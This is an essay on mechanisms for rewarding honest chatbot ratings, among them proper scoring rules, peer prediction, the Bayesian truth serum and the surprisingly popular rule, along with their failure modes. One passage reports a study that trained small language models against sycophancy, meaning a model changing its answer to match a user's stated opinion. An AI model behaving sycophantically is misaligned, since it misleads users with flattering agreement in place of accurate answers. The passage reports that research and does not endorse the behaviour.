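Suppose first that the company will eventually check the answer, and a user reports a probability $q$ that it is right. If the company pays her $q$ dollars when the answer is right and $1-q$ dollars when it is wrong, she can expect to earn more by exaggerating her confidence. For example, if she thinks the chance is 70%, she expects to earn $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when she claims to be certain.

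A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula that gives her the highest expected payment when she reports her true belief. Under the logarithmic rule, she scores $\ln q$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. If her true belief is $p$, her expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$. If her true belief is 70%, she expects a score of −0.61 for reporting 70%, −0.69 for reporting 50% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. The scores are negative, but the company can add a constant to all of them or multiply them by a positive number without changing which report is best.

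Under the logarithmic rule, a user who claims to be certain and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. The quadratic rule avoids this. It doubles the probability she gave to what happened and subtracts $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so every score falls between −1 and 1.

### Why paying for agreement fails

If nobody will check the answer, the obvious alternative is to compare each rating with another rater's. The company could show the same answer to two people and pay both when their ratings match, a rule that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement.

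Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, and users like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. A user who dislikes an answer should raise her estimate of the chance that it is poor from 50% to 78.6%. The chance that the next user likes it is still 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45, or 53.6%. If the company pays her for agreeing with the next user, she does better by pressing thumbs-up on an answer she dislikes.

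The whole group can earn even more by always pressing thumbs-up without reading the answers. Users who do this agree every time, while honest users in this example would agree 62.5% of the time. Always approving is also an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Anyone who gave an honest thumbs-down would lose the payment.

### Turning a rating into a forecast

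*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a way to reward a dissatisfied user for rating honestly. Its mechanism (the rules for turning reports into payments) pays users based on how well their rating predicts another person's rating, rather than on whether the two match.

The company collects a rating from one user and uses it to forecast the next user's rating. Once the next user has rated, the company scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a thumbs-up leads to a forecast of a 71.2% probability that the next user will approve, and a thumbs-down leads to a forecast of 53.6%. These numbers come from the paper's example, which is about products instead of chatbot answers. The expected scores under the logarithmic rule are as follows.

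| | Reports thumbs-up | Reports thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Disliked the answer | −0.76 | −0.69 |

The user who disliked the answer still believes there is a 53.6% chance that the next user will like it. A proper scoring rule pays her the most when the prediction it scores matches her belief. She doesn't need to calculate that prediction herself, as long as she trusts the company to do it correctly.

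The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The company must know how common good answers are and how often users like good and bad ones, and users must share these beliefs. The shared beliefs are called a *common prior*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest estimating from past ratings. A user's opinion must also tell her something about what the next user will think. She must care about the payment, have no other stake in her rating, and expect the other raters to be honest.

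The common prior is especially doubtful when one rater knows more than the others. With the forecasts above, anyone who thinks the next user is more than 63% likely to approve can expect a higher score for approving too. Suppose a historian notices the wrong date for Swiss women's suffrage but expects 80% of people to miss it. Her expected score is −0.52 for a thumbs-up and −0.65 for a thumbs-down, so she does better by endorsing an answer she knows is false.

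Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser recognise this problem. One of their examples is an economist on a review panel who can guess what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. They suggest letting raters report such knowledge separately, so that the company can include it in the forecast. The company would then ask the historian what she expects other people to say as well as what she thinks.

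### Better-paid equilibria

Honesty is one equilibrium of this mechanism, and everyone always pressing thumbs-up is another. In the second case, the forecast is always 71.2% and always comes true, so each person scores $\ln 0.712 = -0.34$. Anyone who switched to thumbs-down alone would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. Honest raters average only −0.63. If the company adds 1.25 to every score so that nobody has to pay, honest raters earn 0.62, while people who always press thumbs-up without reading the answers earn 0.91.

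*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof about two raters answering a single question with two possible ratings. In that case, every incentive-compatible mechanism that asks only for the rating has an equilibrium that reveals nothing and pays raters more than honesty does. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) reports that a later modification makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but that the company still needs to know the full common prior.

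Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser also show how to make the payments add up to zero by having each rater fund someone else's score. The raters then can't all gain at once by colluding. But honest raters with equally good information earn nothing on average, so the company would need another way to pay them for their time.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

A company does not need to know the prior if it asks raters to predict one another's ratings, as in the Bayesian truth serum. It can also have each person rate several answers, which helps it distinguish real agreement from a habit of giving every answer the same rating.

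Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, took the second approach. They considered paid crowdworkers and students grading one another, who can choose how hard to work. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate one answer. Ana also rates a second answer that Ben doesn't see, and Ben rates a third that Ana doesn't see. They each gain a point if they agree on the shared answer and lose a point if Ana's rating of the second matches Ben's rating of the third.

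Suppose half of the answers are right, and Ana and Ben each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time. On a shared answer, both are correct 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. On unrelated answers, each approves half the time, so they agree 50% of the time. Their expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

If Ana and Ben always approve, they agree on the shared answer but also on the unrelated ones, so they score 0. They also score 0 on average if they decide by tossing coins. For example, with coins that come up "approve" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of shared answers and 82% of unrelated ones. If only Ana stops reading, she still scores 0 on average, however careful Ben is.

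More generally, if a share $P$ of answers is right and both raters judge correctly with probability $p$, honest raters expect

$$2(2p-1)^2\,P(1-P)$$

Suppose careful reading takes Ana 50 cents' worth of time per answer. Guessing earns her nothing, so reading is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than $2.78. If the chatbot improves until 95% of its answers are right, her expected score falls to 0.034 and a point has to be worth almost $15. Careful ratings therefore cost more as errors become rarer.

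Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if raters differ in ability or treat some answers differently from others. They also show that the honest equilibrium is essentially the only one if each answer has some chance, however small, of getting a trusted rater who is honest and does better than guessing. The company doesn't have to know who the trusted raters are.

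The theorem requires that ratings have only two options and that careful raters do no worse than chance. Raters must also be unable to coordinate, and the answers must look alike beforehand, so that Ana has no reason to expect her second answer to be harder than her first. The guarantee holds only on average. In the example, the honest raters gain a point 34% of the time, lose one 16% of the time and get nothing otherwise, so a conscientious user could easily conclude that the points were arbitrary.

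### Ratings with more than two options

The same rule can fail if raters have more than two choices. Suppose they can call an answer "wrong", "doubtful" or "right". When Ana thinks an answer is wrong, Ben is more likely than usual to call it either "wrong" or "doubtful". The table shows how much more often each pair of honest ratings occurs on the same answer than on unrelated answers.

| | Ben: wrong | Ben: doubtful | Ben: right |
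|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: wrong | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Ana: doubtful | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Ana: right | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

Shnayder and colleagues call this the Delta matrix. Each entry is

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(\text{Ana } i, \text{Ben } j) - P(\text{Ana } i)\,P(\text{Ben } j)$$

If only identical ratings count as agreement, honest raters expect 0.22, the sum of the diagonal. But if both say "wrong" whenever they think "doubtful", they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and expect 0.26, so the company would be paying them to stop using the middle option.

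Shnayder and colleagues found that the risk was common in practice. They examined 325,523 peer grades from online courses, covering 104 questions. Rewarding simple agreement is safe when only identical grades occur together more often than chance. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and none of those with four or five.

Their alternative, the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, counts two ratings as a match whenever their entry in the matrix is positive. "Wrong" and "doubtful" then match each other, and honest raters have an expected reward of 0.26. No strategy has a higher expected reward, because each matrix entry is counted either once or not at all, and honest reporting counts every positive entry and no negative ones. A rater who always gives the same rating has an expected reward of 0, because every row and column of the matrix sums to zero.

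This property, *informed truthfulness*, means that no combination of strategies earns more than honesty and that rating without looking earns strictly less. Other strategies can still earn as much as honesty. In the example, merging "wrong" and "doubtful" also earns 0.26, because their rows have the same pattern of signs. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for a strict incentive, which is that no two rows and no two columns share a pattern. About half of the course questions met this condition.

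If the company knows which ratings tend to go together, two raters and three answers are enough. If it doesn't, it can estimate the signs from the ratings. To keep raters from influencing their own scores, it splits the answers into two halves and uses the signs from one half to score the other. Given enough answers, honest reporting is then very likely to earn within a small margin of the best possible payment. Shnayder and colleagues derive a required number of answers that grows with the cube of the number of options, so a five-star scale needs about 16 times as many answers as a thumbs rating.

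### A rule that works whatever the other raters do

In an equilibrium, honesty is Ana's best choice only if the other raters are honest too. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removed this condition without requiring the company to know anything about the prior.

Ana and Ben rate the same set of answers, and the company splits the set into two groups. For thumbs ratings, it counts four outcomes in each group: both approve ($a$), only Ana approves ($b$), only Ben approves ($c$), and both disapprove ($d$). It calculates each group's determinant, $ad - bc$, and pays according to the product of the two determinants.

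Suppose Ana and Ben rate ten answers. In the first five, both approve of three and both disapprove of two, so the determinant is 3 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 6. In the second five, both approve of two, both disapprove of two, and only Ana approves of the last, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4. The product is 24. If Ana had approved of everything, $c$ and $d$ would be zero in both groups and she would get nothing. If Ben had reversed all his ratings, the determinants would be −6 and −4, and the product would still be 24.

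Over many such sets, the average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the underlying probabilities. For the two raters who are right 80% of the time, the determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If Ana reverses a random tenth of her ratings, the determinant falls to 0.8 × 0.09 and her average payment falls by 36%. Every reporting strategy multiplies the determinant by some number between −1 and 1, so no strategy can raise her average payment above what honest reports earn, whatever Ben does.

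Kong calls such a mechanism *dominantly truthful*. If at least one suitably informed peer is honest, Ana earns strictly more by being honest than by using any other strategy, except consistently relabelling her ratings. If everyone else always approves, however, she earns nothing whether she is honest or not. The theorem also assumes that she uses the same strategy for every answer. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) reports a new proof that relaxes this assumption for her as long as the other raters are consistent.

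The mechanism needs at least two answers for each possible rating, so four for thumbs and ten for a five-star scale. Earlier mechanisms could offer this guarantee only approximately with a finite number of answers. At the minimum, however, the guarantee holds only on average. With four answers, each group contains just two, and its determinant is zero unless each rater gives one thumbs up and one thumbs down. The two honest raters in the example would get nothing about 92% of the time, gain a point about 6% of the time and lose one about 2% of the time. A company would want many more than four answers so that individual payments depend more on care than on luck.

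In the 2026 paper, Kong proves that no mechanism with these guarantees can use fewer answers. If two raters use scales of different sizes, such as five stars and thumbs up or down, the one with the larger scale must earn zero on average, however many answers they rate. A simpler four-answer rule in the same paper rewards both raters in that case. It protects against random relabelling and ratings given without looking at the answers, but a rater can sometimes gain by merging two options.

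| Mechanism | What the company must know beforehand | Answers needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | The full common prior | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium, but others may pay more |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That careful raters do no worse than chance | 3 | Honesty with full effort is the best-paid equilibrium |
| Correlated Agreement | Which ratings tend to go together | 3 | Nothing pays more than honesty, and not looking pays less |
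| Kong's determinant | Nothing about the prior | 2 per option | Honesty is a best choice whatever the others do |

### Why altering an honest rating can't help

All four mechanisms rely on the same fact about information, which Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, turned into a general recipe. Pay Ana according to how much her rating reveals about Ben's. The standard measure is *mutual information*:

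$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

It is zero when the two ratings are unrelated and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. Suppose Ana forms an honest opinion $X$ and then reports something else, $X'$. She might exaggerate, merge two options or toss a coin, but she learns nothing new about the answer by doing so. The *data processing inequality* states that in this case

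$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Altering her opinion can remove information about Ben's rating but can't add any. The table applies three measures to the raters who are right 80% of the time, and assumes Ben is always honest.

| What Ana does | Mutual information (bits) | Squared determinant | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.096 | 0.0081 | 0.18 |
| Reverses a tenth of her ratings at random | 0.061 | 0.0052 | 0.144 |
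| Always approves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every rating | 0.096 | 0.0081 | −0.18 |

Reversing every rating preserves all the information, so the first two measures give it the same score as honest reporting. Ana scores lower on the third if she alone reverses her ratings, but if Ben did the same, both would score 0.18 again. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism that works without knowing the prior can reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling. Shnayder and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, since raters would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

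The same argument explains the earliest mechanism's strength and weakness. In the example with good and poor answers, a forecast of the next rating made without the first user's rating would score −0.647 on average. Her honest rating raises the average to −0.632, and the gain of 0.015 is the mutual information between the two ratings, measured with natural logarithms. But the company calculates its forecasts from a fixed prior. If everyone always approves, the ratings contain no information, yet the company still pays users when the next person approves, as it forecast with 71.2% probability. The later mechanisms pay nothing in that case because they measure the relation between the ratings people actually gave.

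A company can't pay raters the mutual information, because calculating it requires the exact probability of every pair of ratings. Kong notes that no formula applied to a fixed number of answers estimates mutual information without bias. The squared determinant can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of answers, because calculating it involves only multiplying and adding probabilities.

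The inequality limits what Ana can gain by changing an opinion she has already formed. It doesn't stop her from basing that opinion on something easier to judge than accuracy, such as the answer's length, if she expects Ben to do the same.

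## Asking raters to predict other raters

The historian in the last section earned more by endorsing a date she knew was wrong, because she expected most people to miss the mistake. A company could remove that incentive by asking her two questions: whether the answer is right, and what share of other raters will say so. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based a payment rule on questions like these and called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. He and two colleagues later used the same two questions to work out which answer is correct.

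### How the serum scores a rater

The serum gives each rater two scores. Her *information score* compares the actual share of raters who gave her answer, $\bar x_k$, with the share that raters predicted, $\bar y_k$:

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

A rater's score is positive when her answer is more common than raters predicted. The predicted share is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions, which is based on the average of their logarithms.

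Suppose raters judge the claim that Swiss women got the vote in 1959. Sixty percent call it true and 40% call it false, but the raters' predicted shares were 75% and 25%. Everyone who said "false" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who said "true" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority scores higher because it is larger than the raters predicted.

The *prediction score* rewards each rater for forecasting the split correctly. If she predicts a share $y_k$ for each answer, she gets

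$$\sum_k \bar x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}$$

This is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. A rater who predicted 75% and 25% scores −0.05. As with the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% risks an infinite penalty. When the two scores count equally, the group's scores add up to zero, so the company would again have to pay raters separately for their time.

### Why honesty pays

People tend to give higher estimates of how common a view is if they hold it themselves. This is reasonable, because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others will think.

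Suppose raters know that 90% of people call a claim of this kind true when it is true, and 60% do when it is false. Before judging the claim, they think it has a 4 in 7 chance of being true. By Bayes' rule, a rater who finds the claim convincing raises that chance to 2 in 3 and predicts that 80% of people will say "true". A rater who doubts it lowers the chance to 1 in 4 and predicts 67.5%. If the claim is false, 60% of people will say "true", and the average prediction will be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5 = 75%, as in the example.

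The doubter expects 32.5% of people to agree with her, but she knows that people on the other side expect only 20% to say "false". From her position, "false" will probably turn out to be more common than the average prediction, so she does best by saying it. The same reasoning leads the believer to say "true". These are their expected information scores in a large group:

| | Reports "true" | Reports "false" |
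|---|---|---|
| Thinks the claim is true | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| Thinks the claim is false | −0.13 | +0.19 |

A historian who is certain that the claim is false expects about +0.50 for saying so and −0.22 for going along with the majority. (The first figure is slightly above 0.47 because the geometric mean of these predictions for "false" is 24%, not 25%.)

The serum still requires raters to have the same starting beliefs, to care about the payment and to expect honesty from one another. Unlike Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's mechanism, it doesn't require the company to know those beliefs.

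### Small groups

The guarantee holds only in large groups, and how large depends on the raters' beliefs, which the company doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, revised from a 2012 paper) gives an example with three raters. One had a good experience and expects the other two to be honest. Her expected score is −0.45 if she reports honestly and +0.30 if she lies. With so few reports, the formula adds an imaginary vote to each side to avoid zeros. This pulls the shares towards 50%, so the less popular opinion looks surprisingly common.

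Their *robust* version asks the same two questions but scores the answers differently. Suppose Ben predicts that 70% of people will approve of an answer. The mechanism shifts his prediction by 30 points, the distance to the nearer end of the scale, raising it to 100% if Ana approves and lowering it to 40% if she doesn't. It then treats the adjusted figure as Ana's forecast of Cleo's rating and scores it with the quadratic rule. It also scores Ana's own prediction.

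The quadratic rule pays more, on average, for a forecast closer to what Ana believes. Witkowski and Parkes prove that her honest opinion moves Ben's prediction to whichever of the two possible values is closer to her belief. In their three-rater example, the expected information score is 0.79 for honesty and 0.66 for lying. The result holds for any group of three or more, and payments are never negative. But the mechanism handles only yes-or-no reports, and raters must still start with the same beliefs.

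### Whether the serum changes what people report

The best-known field test of the Bayesian truth serum was a survey of psychologists at American universities, published in 2012. Anonymously, 2,155 of them said whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. They also estimated how many other psychologists had done so and how many of those would admit it. The researchers promised to donate to charity on behalf of every respondent. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as scored using the serum.

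That group admitted to some practices more often. In that group, 22.5% said they had stopped collecting data early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the other group. Similarly, 35.0% said they had presented an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27.0%. More also admitted to falsifying data (1.7% compared with 0.6%), though that difference could be chance. Admission rates for several common practices differed little between the groups.

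The respondents received a link to Prelec's paper but no explanation of the formula. The experiment therefore shows that people can become more candid when they believe honesty will be rewarded, whatever formula determines the reward. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty, since the researchers did not know what each psychologist had done. And the psychologists knew the truth about their own conduct and had a motive to hide it, whereas a chatbot user who approves of a wrong date usually believes it and has nothing to hide.

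The serum can also score a model's own answers, without human raters. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had small models answer each true-or-false question 64 times after a user had stated an opinion. Each time, the model also predicted what percentage of people would say "true", and its serum score became the training reward. When the user stated an opinion, one model changed its answer on 23% of 100 test questions before training and 4% afterwards.

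Three of the four other models showed no clear change on this test. The robust serum has a stronger guarantee, but it did not produce a significant reduction in the first model either. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from the extra reward for rarer answers rather than from the theorem about honesty.

### The surprisingly popular rule

The serum pays people to report what they think, and it works equally well for questions of taste, which have no correct answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the two questions to find the truth instead. Its *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In the Swiss example, "false" got 40% of the votes and the prediction was 25%, so the rule selects it over the majority's answer.

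The argument for the rule assumes that raters know what share of them would say "true" in each case, for example 90% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. They don't know which case they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If the claim is true, more raters say "true" than the average prediction, and if it is false, fewer do. Either way, the correct answer is more popular than raters predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions whenever the correct answer isn't unanimous.

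Asking raters how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict other raters' answers. The paper constructs two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and the rest vote no with 83% confidence. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no formula based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

The proof assumes a very large group of ideal reasoners who know how people would vote in each situation and whose errors are independent once the truth is fixed. It also assumes honest answers. Someone who wants an option to win can predict a very low share for it, which makes its actual share look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying raters according to their scores under the serum. But even if everyone answers honestly, the rule can select a wrong answer when the available evidence is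 misleading.

### What the first experiments found

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on statements about American state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. Each statement said that a state's largest city was its capital, as in "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania". Most people said this was true and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, but there were more of them than the group predicted.

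A survey about art shows how the rule can correct a bias that everyone shares. Art professionals and graduate students guessed the prices of 90 works. The average professional had about a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals priced such a work that high only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. Because they also predicted few votes for a high price, a work was classed as expensive under the rule if only about 25% of them voted for a high price.

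The rule reduced errors by only 14% on 80 trivia questions, which Prelec and colleagues had chosen so that the majority was wrong about half the time in a pilot test. The questions about capitals were also likely to mislead people. The majority is wrong less often on ordinary questions, so the rule would have fewer errors to fix and could overturn more verdicts that were already right.

### Later tests

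Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, found large gains from using predictions on a related task. They asked 1,152 online workers to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, and in most versions also to predict how others would rank them. When workers gave full rankings of four items and full predictions, combining the two produced overall rankings that had a correlation of 0.62 with the true order, compared with 0.40 when the same method of combining rankings was used without the predictions.

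The rule has given much weaker results for forecasts. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared it with majority voting for predicting the outcomes of sports events and elections.

| Correct forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
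| Election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Election races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Election races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Most of these differences amount to a few games or races, so chance could explain them. The pattern is still plausible, because the rule depends on a minority with real knowledge, and people who call themselves experts may not have it.

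*Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (2018) reported that the rule beat every alternative. In a corrigendum, Lee, Danileiko and Vi fixed a coding error and found that the rule had picked 170 of 256 winners, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people. The rule wrongly picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers because 22% of people chose the Browns, while people predicted on average that 20% would. Even with 100 raters, a share of 22% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, much larger than that two-point gap.

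The rule has also failed with AI raters. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), it did worse than majority voting at combining the answers of language models.

### A two-question rating for chatbot answers

A chatbot company could put these questions under an answer:

1. Is this answer accurate? (Yes / No / I can't tell)
2. Out of 100 other people who rate this answer, how many will say yes?

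The art survey came close to this format. People gave each work a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and estimated the percentage of others who would give it a thumbs-up, but the 2017 paper didn't use those responses. A thumbs-up for a painting reflects taste, so there was no correct answer for the rule to identify. For the same reason, the company should ask users whether an answer is accurate rather than whether they liked it.

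The most useful result would be a list of persuasive answers that informed users recognize as wrong. Suppose 100 people rate the answer that gives 1959 as the date. Thirty of them know the date is wrong, say no and expect 25% of people to say the same. The other 70 say yes and expect only 5% to disagree. The average prediction for "no" is 11%, far below the actual 30%. A majority vote would reward the answer, but the gap between 30% and 11% suggests that the dissenters know something the majority doesn't.

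The same pattern can come from people who are wrong and know that their view is unusual. Suppose a chatbot says that astronauts landed on the Moon, and 10% of raters call this inaccurate. They expect 12% of people to agree with them, while everyone else expects 3%. The average prediction is 3.9%, so the rule would mark a true answer as false. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how many people would doubt the landings if they were real.

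Using the gap to choose which answers to check would therefore be safer than training directly on the rule's output. A company can use its checked sample to see how often answers with a large gap are wrong, and whether they include errors that ordinary thumbs-downs miss.

The second question might also offset some preferences for style. If raters know that people tend to believe confident answers, they will predict more approval for those answers, which will then need more votes to count as surprisingly popular. The question would not offset biases that raters don't know about.

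### The burden on the user

People in the trivia experiment, who had agreed to answer 80 questions for $5, took an average of 17 seconds to judge a statement, state their confidence and predict other people's answers. Nam and colleagues found that chatbot users rarely press even one feedback button. Asking for a percentage would probably put off many of the users who do.

Some users who did respond would guess. Prelec and colleagues expect that people who find the prediction hard will choose 50% or a random number, which pulls the result back towards a majority vote. In the trivia experiment, the only one with online crowdworkers, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other experiments. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, but chatbot users in a hurry could easily make equally uninformative predictions.

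A company could reduce the work by asking some raters whether the answer is accurate and others, chosen at random, only to predict how raters will respond. This works with the surprisingly popular rule, which for a yes-or-no question needs only the share of raters who say yes and the average prediction of that share. It doesn't work with the Bayesian truth serum, which scores each person on both their own rating and their prediction. Both methods need many people to rate the same answer, which doesn't happen in a private chat.

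## Why the guarantees weaken with everyday users

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum give raters a reason to report their opinions honestly. But a chatbot company needs ratings that reflect how accurate its answers are, and it wants them from unpaid users who are each using the chatbot alone, for their own purposes.

### Honest ratings can still be wrong

An honest rating can still be wrong, because the user may believe a false answer. A rule that only compares her ratings with other people's may give her a higher score for sharing a popular mistake. In the earlier example of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Ana and Ben each judged 80% of answers correctly, made independent mistakes and had an expected score of 0.18. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would be no more accurate, but their ratings would match on every answer they both rated and in half of the comparisons between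 unrelated answers. Their expected score would rise to 0.50.

Payment can still improve accuracy by giving people a reason to look things up. This works only if looking things up helps, and it didn't reliably help in the study by Yazan and colleagues.

### Why a score may not motivate users

Users have no duty or incentive to judge consistently, as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*. The guarantees in the last two sections apply to people who want the payment. A score gives a user no reason to rate more carefully if she can't spend it or never looks at it.

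Paying users for careful ratings would be expensive. If careful reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, a million careful ratings would cost at least $500,000. Payments would also attract people who ask questions only to get paid for rating the answers.

Even paid raters may not respond as the theory predicts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". Lehmann attributes much of this to the mechanisms' complexity, because an incentive doesn't work if people can't see how their reports affect their pay. A company could tell users that honest ratings earn the most, but this would work only if users believed it.

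### Finding a second rater

Most chatbot answers have only one reader. To get more ratings of the same answer, the company could save its answer to a common question and show it to everyone who asks. But that answer couldn't account for a user's earlier messages or how much she already knows, and it could go out of date. Saving answers also wouldn't help with questions that few people share, such as one about a bug in a person's own code.

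A company could show a user's conversation to other users and ask them to rate it. This might expose her medical history or her employer's documents, and removing her name wouldn't help if other details identified her. Removing those details too would take away context the raters need. They couldn't tell, for example, whether a diet suited her illness.

Saved answers to common questions would be the easiest to compare, but the company also needs peer prediction least for these answers. Kabir and colleagues' labellers took about 25 minutes to check an answer. If a thousand people will see the same answer, the company can afford to pay someone to check it once.

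The rules that compare ratings across several answers also require the answers to look alike before anyone reads them, but users choose their own topics. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate the same answer about a recipe, and each also rates a different answer about tax law. If people nearly always approve of recipes, their ratings will match more often on the recipe than across the two tax answers, and the rule will reward them even if neither has read the recipe.

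### When judging tone pays better than checking facts

Raters can recognise many other features without judging whether an answer is true. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, illustrate the problem with students who grade one another's essays. A student can quickly see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes, but judging its argument takes work. If all the students grade by the same easily noticed feature, their grades will agree closely but contain little information about quality.

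A confident tone could be such a signal for chatbot answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and, independently, half sound confident. Ana and Ben stop checking facts and approve of whatever sounds confident. Each reads the tone correctly 95% of the time, so they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of shared answers. Their ratings of unrelated answers agree 50% of the time, so their expected score is 0.905 − 0.5 = 0.405.

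| Ana's expected score | Ben checks facts | Ben judges tone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks facts | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ana judges tone | 0 | 0.405 |

Checking facts and judging tone are both equilibria, but judging tone earns raters more than twice as much, even before counting the effort it saves. Ana and Ben can both end up judging tone without conspiring. If each meets raters of both kinds, checking facts earns more only when more than 69% of the other raters also check facts.

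Kong's determinant rule has the same weakness. The squared determinant is 0.0081 when both raters check facts and 0.041 when both judge tone, so the rule would pay them about five times as much for judging tone. Kong's guarantee that honesty is a best choice whatever others do assumes that Ana has only one opinion to report. Here she can form two, one about the facts and one about the tone, and the company can't tell from her rating which one she reported.

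Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every mechanism that uses only raters' reports, works with any group of three or more raters, and needs no prior knowledge of how their opinions are related. For each such mechanism, there are situations where honest, careful rating is not the equilibrium that pays raters the most. If careful rating takes effort, there are also situations where all raters would be better off using the low-effort signal.

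The proof compares two patterns of opinion, and the mechanism rewards the first at least as well as the second. If a low-effort signal follows the first pattern and careful judgments follow the second, raters do at least as well using the low-effort signal, with less work. This doesn't happen with every low-effort signal. If Ana and Ben could read tone correctly only 70% of the time, they would score 0.08 for judging it, and checking facts would be the better choice unless it took too much effort.

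### How many answers the company would have to verify

The company can make checking facts more attractive with *spot checks*, which compare randomly chosen ratings with verified verdicts. Gao and colleagues score a spot check much as Dasgupta and Ghosh score a pair of raters, with verified verdicts in place of Ben's ratings. On a spot-checked answer, Ana can expect 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 if she checks facts and 0 if she judges tone.

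Suppose everyone else judges tone. The company verifies a share $v$ of the answers and scores the rest by peer prediction. Ana expects $0.3v$ for checking facts and $0.405(1-v)$ for judging tone, so checking facts pays better only if

$$v > \frac{0.405}{0.405 + 0.3} \approx 57\%$$

If verified answers carry ten times the stake, the 0.3 becomes 3 and the required share falls to about 12%.

Both figures leave out the effort involved. They are also based on the assumptions that the verdicts are always correct, that Ana can't tell which answers the company will verify, and that she cares only about her average payment. The result also depends on tone being unrelated to accuracy. If 60% of confident answers were right and 60% of unconfident ones were wrong, people who rated answers by tone would earn something on verified answers too. The company would then have to verify about 63% of answers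 at equal stakes.

A less demanding goal is for raters to be better off when everyone rates carefully than when everyone judges by tone. At equal stakes, this requires verifying about 43% of answers. But a group that already judged by tone could continue to do so, because no one would gain by being the first to change.

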